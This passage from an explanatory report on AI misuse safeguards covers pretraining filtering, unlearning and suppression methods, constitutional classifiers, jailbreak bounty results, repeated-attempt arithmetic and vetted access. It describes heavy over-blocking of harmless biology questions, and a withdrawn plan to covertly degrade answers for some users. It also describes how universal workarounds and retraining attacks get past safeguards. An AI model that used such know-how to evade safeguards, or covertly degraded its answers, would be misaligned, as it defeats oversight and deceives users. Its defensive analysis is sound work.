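Stronger suppression can't explain the last increase, since c was lower for the largest model. The harm to biology, however, was worst in the smallest model, at +1.01, compared with +0.59 in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a small model does not separate medicine from related subjects until late in pretraining, so early suppression damages them together.

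Starting the suppression later made medicine harder to restore, but the benefit shrank as the models grew. At 521 million parameters, suppression from the beginning took about 85% as much retraining to undo as suppression that started 60% of the way through, and it did less harm to the model's biology and general knowledge.

### What a high retraining cost means

In the largest model, undoing DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering. A method that only kept knowledge out should not do much better than filtering, so DETER must have made medicine harder to learn than it is for a model that has simply read little about it. This protection is useful, but it doesn't mean that DETER removed more knowledge. The circuit-broken models in "Experimental models with a deliberately hidden skill" kept nearly all of a skill that fine-tuning could hardly recover. Some medical knowledge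 could likewise remain in a DETER model, and an attacker might find a faster way to recover it than fine-tuning on PubMed.

Restoring the capability also takes little training in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained with about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20 billion tokens for the largest model. The 2.09 million tokens that restored the capability in medicine are about 0.01% of that. They amount to the text of a few hundred research papers, which a single modern AI chip could process in minutes.

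Predicting PubMed papers is easier than learning medicine, however, because a model can improve a good deal by picking up the style of medical research. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models well after PubMed loss had recovered, to 0.08% of the pretraining data. At the end, the DETER models still did worse on medical test questions than the filtered models, but by then no worse than the models with word filtering.

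The choice of goal may also explain why filtering looks so much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, retraining on 0.10 million tokens overcame the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of biological threats, which a model can't pick up from the style of a paper, and its models were almost seven times as large. The number of retraining tokens therefore means little unless one also knows what the attacker had to achieve and what material they had.

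### Comparing the methods

The table summarises the evidence on the resources a developer needs to apply each method and an attacker needs to overcome it. The DETER entry is based on the assumption that suppression steps take about as much computing as ordinary training steps.

| Method | Harm to wanted skills | Cost to the developer | Effort to restore the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Varies, often worst in nearby subjects | Low | Often a few examples |
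| Filtering later training only, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Apparently small | Low | Most of the skill was still there |
| Filtering all pretraining data | Small, except in nearby subjects | A full training run for each version | About the same as teaching the subject |
| GRAM | Small | About one training run, but more complex software | About the same as with filtering |
| DETER | Small in general, larger in nearby subjects | About 2% more training steps than filtering | 3 to 20 times as much as with filtering |

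Unlearning is the only one of these methods that a developer can apply after training has finished. The others require the developer to decide beforehand what the model should not learn, which developers don't always know. Moonshot noticed the hacking skill while K3.1 Pro was in training, long after K3's pretraining had ended. When a skill is discovered that late, the developer can limit its further growth, remove it by unlearning, or rely on refusals and the measures in "Filters and access limits around the model".

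Users can remove any refusal from an open-weight model, so a developer who plans ahead has good reason to start with filtering. Mislabelled data is a serious weakness of filtering, and GRAM's results with half the labels missing suggest that GRAM could help. Suppression steps could then make the capability even harder to restore through retraining. Nobody has yet shown how well these methods work together, and Glarou and Jaggi left combining DETER with word filtering to later research.

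The harm to wanted skills depends heavily on the subject. Medicine overlaps with biology, and every method in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment made the models worse at biology. Hacking overlaps so much with programming that removing it properly might ruin a model's usefulness to programmers. A rare language would be easier to leave out. If a developer filtered every Hungarian text from pretraining, the model would lose little else, and a user could not get a translation by rewording the request.

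Even then, someone could teach an open-weight model Hungarian if doing so took little effort. Learning a new language takes a lot of text, but Hungarian text is easy to find. For dangerous subjects, the best protection may be that the material is scarce, because an attacker who can't find the documents can't retrain the model on them or paste them into a prompt.

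## Filters and access limits around the model

When a skill such as hacking is too hard to remove, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can leave it in the model and control who uses it and for what. Anthropic takes this approach with Fable and Mythos. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards around it. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

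### Training a classifier from written rules

The main safeguard is a classifier that checks requests or replies and blocks the forbidden ones. A classifier for dangerous knowledge has to learn from examples which chemistry questions to block, because it has no equivalent of the preset voice that OpenAI's check on GPT-4o compares replies with.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated these examples from written rules:

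1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for instance, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests of every kind on the list, along with harmless and harmful replies.
3. Other software translated and reworded these texts and recast them in the style of known workarounds. A language model also invented new attacks.
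4. The team fine-tuned language models to tell the two kinds of text apart, and added ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms.

If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without touching the main model.

The system had two classifiers. One read the request before the model answered. The other checked the reply as the model wrote it, and after each token estimated

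p(y = 1 | t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>k</sub>),

the probability that the complete reply would be harmful (y = 1), given its first k tokens. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the reply off. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also interrupts more harmless ones.

### Tests in 2025

Anthropic first tried a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single workaround that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. The team focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon and could not tell which ones were wrong.

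The testers tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on this, and at least 3,200. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product.

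The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it on thousands of artificially generated attempts to get around the model's refusals and obtain help with chemical weapons. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attempts got through. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

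Another comparison shows how much of the protection came from refusal training. The team took a sample of the prompts that the human testers had written and ran them on different systems:

| System | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

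The first figure is probably low because many testers changed the questions so much that even a willing model no longer gave the forbidden information. Refusal training prevented about an eighth of the harmful answers, and the classifiers prevented nearly all the rest. The testers were trying to get past a model that refuses, so refusal training would probably do better against people who simply ask.

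In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants got past at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got through all eight questions, each in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their workarounds universal and another borderline.

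The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have retrained them as soon as it noticed a successful workaround.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the system with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with the request, because a text that looks harmless on its own may be harmful as the answer to a particular question. Checking this way took more computation, so they added a first check that uses less.

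The first check is a linear probe. It uses internal activity that the guarded model produces anyway, so it can score every conversation with almost no extra compute. It passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then based its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Because the probe does not block conversations itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

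The table compares four versions. A workaround counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Testers' attempts | Serious workarounds | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
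| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious workarounds on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal workarounds for the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

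Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. With two workarounds of a kind that had caused problems for the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. In the formula s = (1 − r) × a, these workarounds lower both the refusal rate r and the accuracy a. The difference between the two results suggests that a better workaround might reduce accuracy less.

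### Independent tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model as to get past another released six months earlier. It has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that some models went from resisting attacks for 10 minutes to 7 hours, which is consistent with the 40-fold difference.

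Companies defend some subjects much better than others. Davies reported that getting past the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to get past. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributed the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Developers therefore can't expect refusals to become reliable just because models become more capable.

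The UK AI Security Institute had similar results in 2026. In February it announced an automated technique that produces universal workarounds against the best-defended systems. In May The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies' team at the institute needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. CybersecAsia reports that the institute found a universal workaround for GPT-5.5 within hours, and that OpenAI added detection systems to the model's successor, GPT-5.6.

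Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, did better in early tests. Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme found no universal workaround in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester combined harmful requests about cyberattacks with 30 publicly known techniques, and the system complied with none of the single-message requests. But the UK institute made progress towards a universal workaround in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal workarounds, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much harm.

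### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The arithmetic of repeated requests to a refusing model applies to filters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At the 4.4% success rate from 2025, 16 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

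As with refusals, real attempts are not independent, because a filter tends to block the same text again. Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose one in ten attackers has a method that works 10% of the time, and the other nine have no working method. The average attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, but after 100 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded.

Other kinds of dependence help the attackers. They learn from failures, which may be why all four successes in the public challenge came at the end, although the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have contributed. Attackers can also share what they learn, so once someone publishes a working method, the next person may succeed on the first try.

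Anthropic worries most about universal workarounds for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of steps and assume, from their best tester's results, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. With a universal workaround, the steps are no longer independent, because a method that works for one will probably work for the others.

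Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose that after each failed attempt the company closes the account with probability d. The chance that the user succeeds before losing the account is at most

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p = 0.01) and a 10% chance of getting the account banned (d = 0.1), the user has about a 9% chance of succeeding before a ban, however many attempts they planned. An account lasts about nine attempts on average. But an attacker who opens ten accounts gets about 92 attempts and a 62% chance of success, almost the same as with 100 attempts and no bans. Bans therefore do little unless the company also makes it hard to open new accounts.

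The company also has to avoid banning innocent people. At a block rate of 0.05%, a filter stops 500 of every million requests. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, ten of those million are, so at least 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. Repeated blocks are better evidence of an attack than a single one, but they can also come from a toxicologist asking questions for work. A person may have to review the conversations before the company closes an account.

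Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. These records can reveal an attack spread over many requests that each look harmless. The company says it logs every time an employee looks at the data and does not use the data for training, but customers with confidential material still give up some privacy.

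### Access for vetted users

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, and they can also give legitimate experts access to skills that a company withholds from everyone else. A classifier sees only the text, and a security consultant and a criminal may ask for the same thing in the same words. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
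|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until the company has better ways to identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

The second group is ordinary work for security professionals, who need a legitimate way past the filter. At first, Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. By November 2026, others could apply through two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Business customers outside the cybersecurity scheme can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug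 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They benefit from the model's security skills but can't ask it for whatever they like.

OpenAI started a similar programme in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. They could use a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security tasks. The programme checks individuals' identities automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic instead gives trusted users the same model as other users, with looser safeguards.

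If the company vets users, it knows whom to hold responsible for misuse and whose access to withdraw. Vetting does not stop an approved user from misusing the model or a thief from using an approved account, so the company still needs to monitor use.

### Withdrawing access in June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a workaround that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately.

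Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the workaround got past a filter but gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of proportion to it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

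Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the system would block a new one. The new classifier also wrongly flagged more routine programming.

Anthropic has since proposed grading workarounds from 0 to 4, based on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. A workaround that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0. The scale could help governments tell a minor failure from a serious one, though Anthropic, which wrote the draft, has an interest in how governments judge its products.

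### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin because, if the classifier stops everything that looks even slightly like an attack, a workaround that gets a little past its limit still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

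The restrictions affected biologists most. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and when a journalist asked it "What is protein?", the system switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. At launch, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of all sessions, but an average like this can hide a much higher rate for a small group. For example, if biologists make 1% of all requests and a filter blocks 5% of theirs and no one else's, the overall rate is only 0.05%.

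Fable makes blocking less disruptive by passing a blocked request to a less capable model and telling the user. Someone with an ordinary question about proteins will probably still get a good answer, but the fallback is less helpful to a drug developer who needs the stronger model.

Anthropic later narrowed the filters. It rewrote the biology rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms and laboratory results then mostly went through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, many of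 the earlier blocks added little protection.

A restriction that users can't see also makes it harder to tell what a model can do. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 give worse answers, without notice, to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Researchers objected for this reason, and within days the company withdrew the plan (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It switched to openly passing those requests to the weaker model. To users, the hidden version would have looked much like a password-locked model.

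### When the weights are public

All these safeguards depend on the company running the model. The classifiers are separate programs, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Even the linear probe is an extra calculation that the user can leave out. The company has no account to close, and a workaround keeps working in the copies people already have. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to get past than closed ones.

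Theft would have the same effect. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos. A company that relies on outside safeguards therefore has to protect the weights as carefully as it would without filters.

Filters around one company's model also can't prevent anyone from using another company's model. An attacker can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking skill, on a private computer, where Fable's classifiers have no effect.
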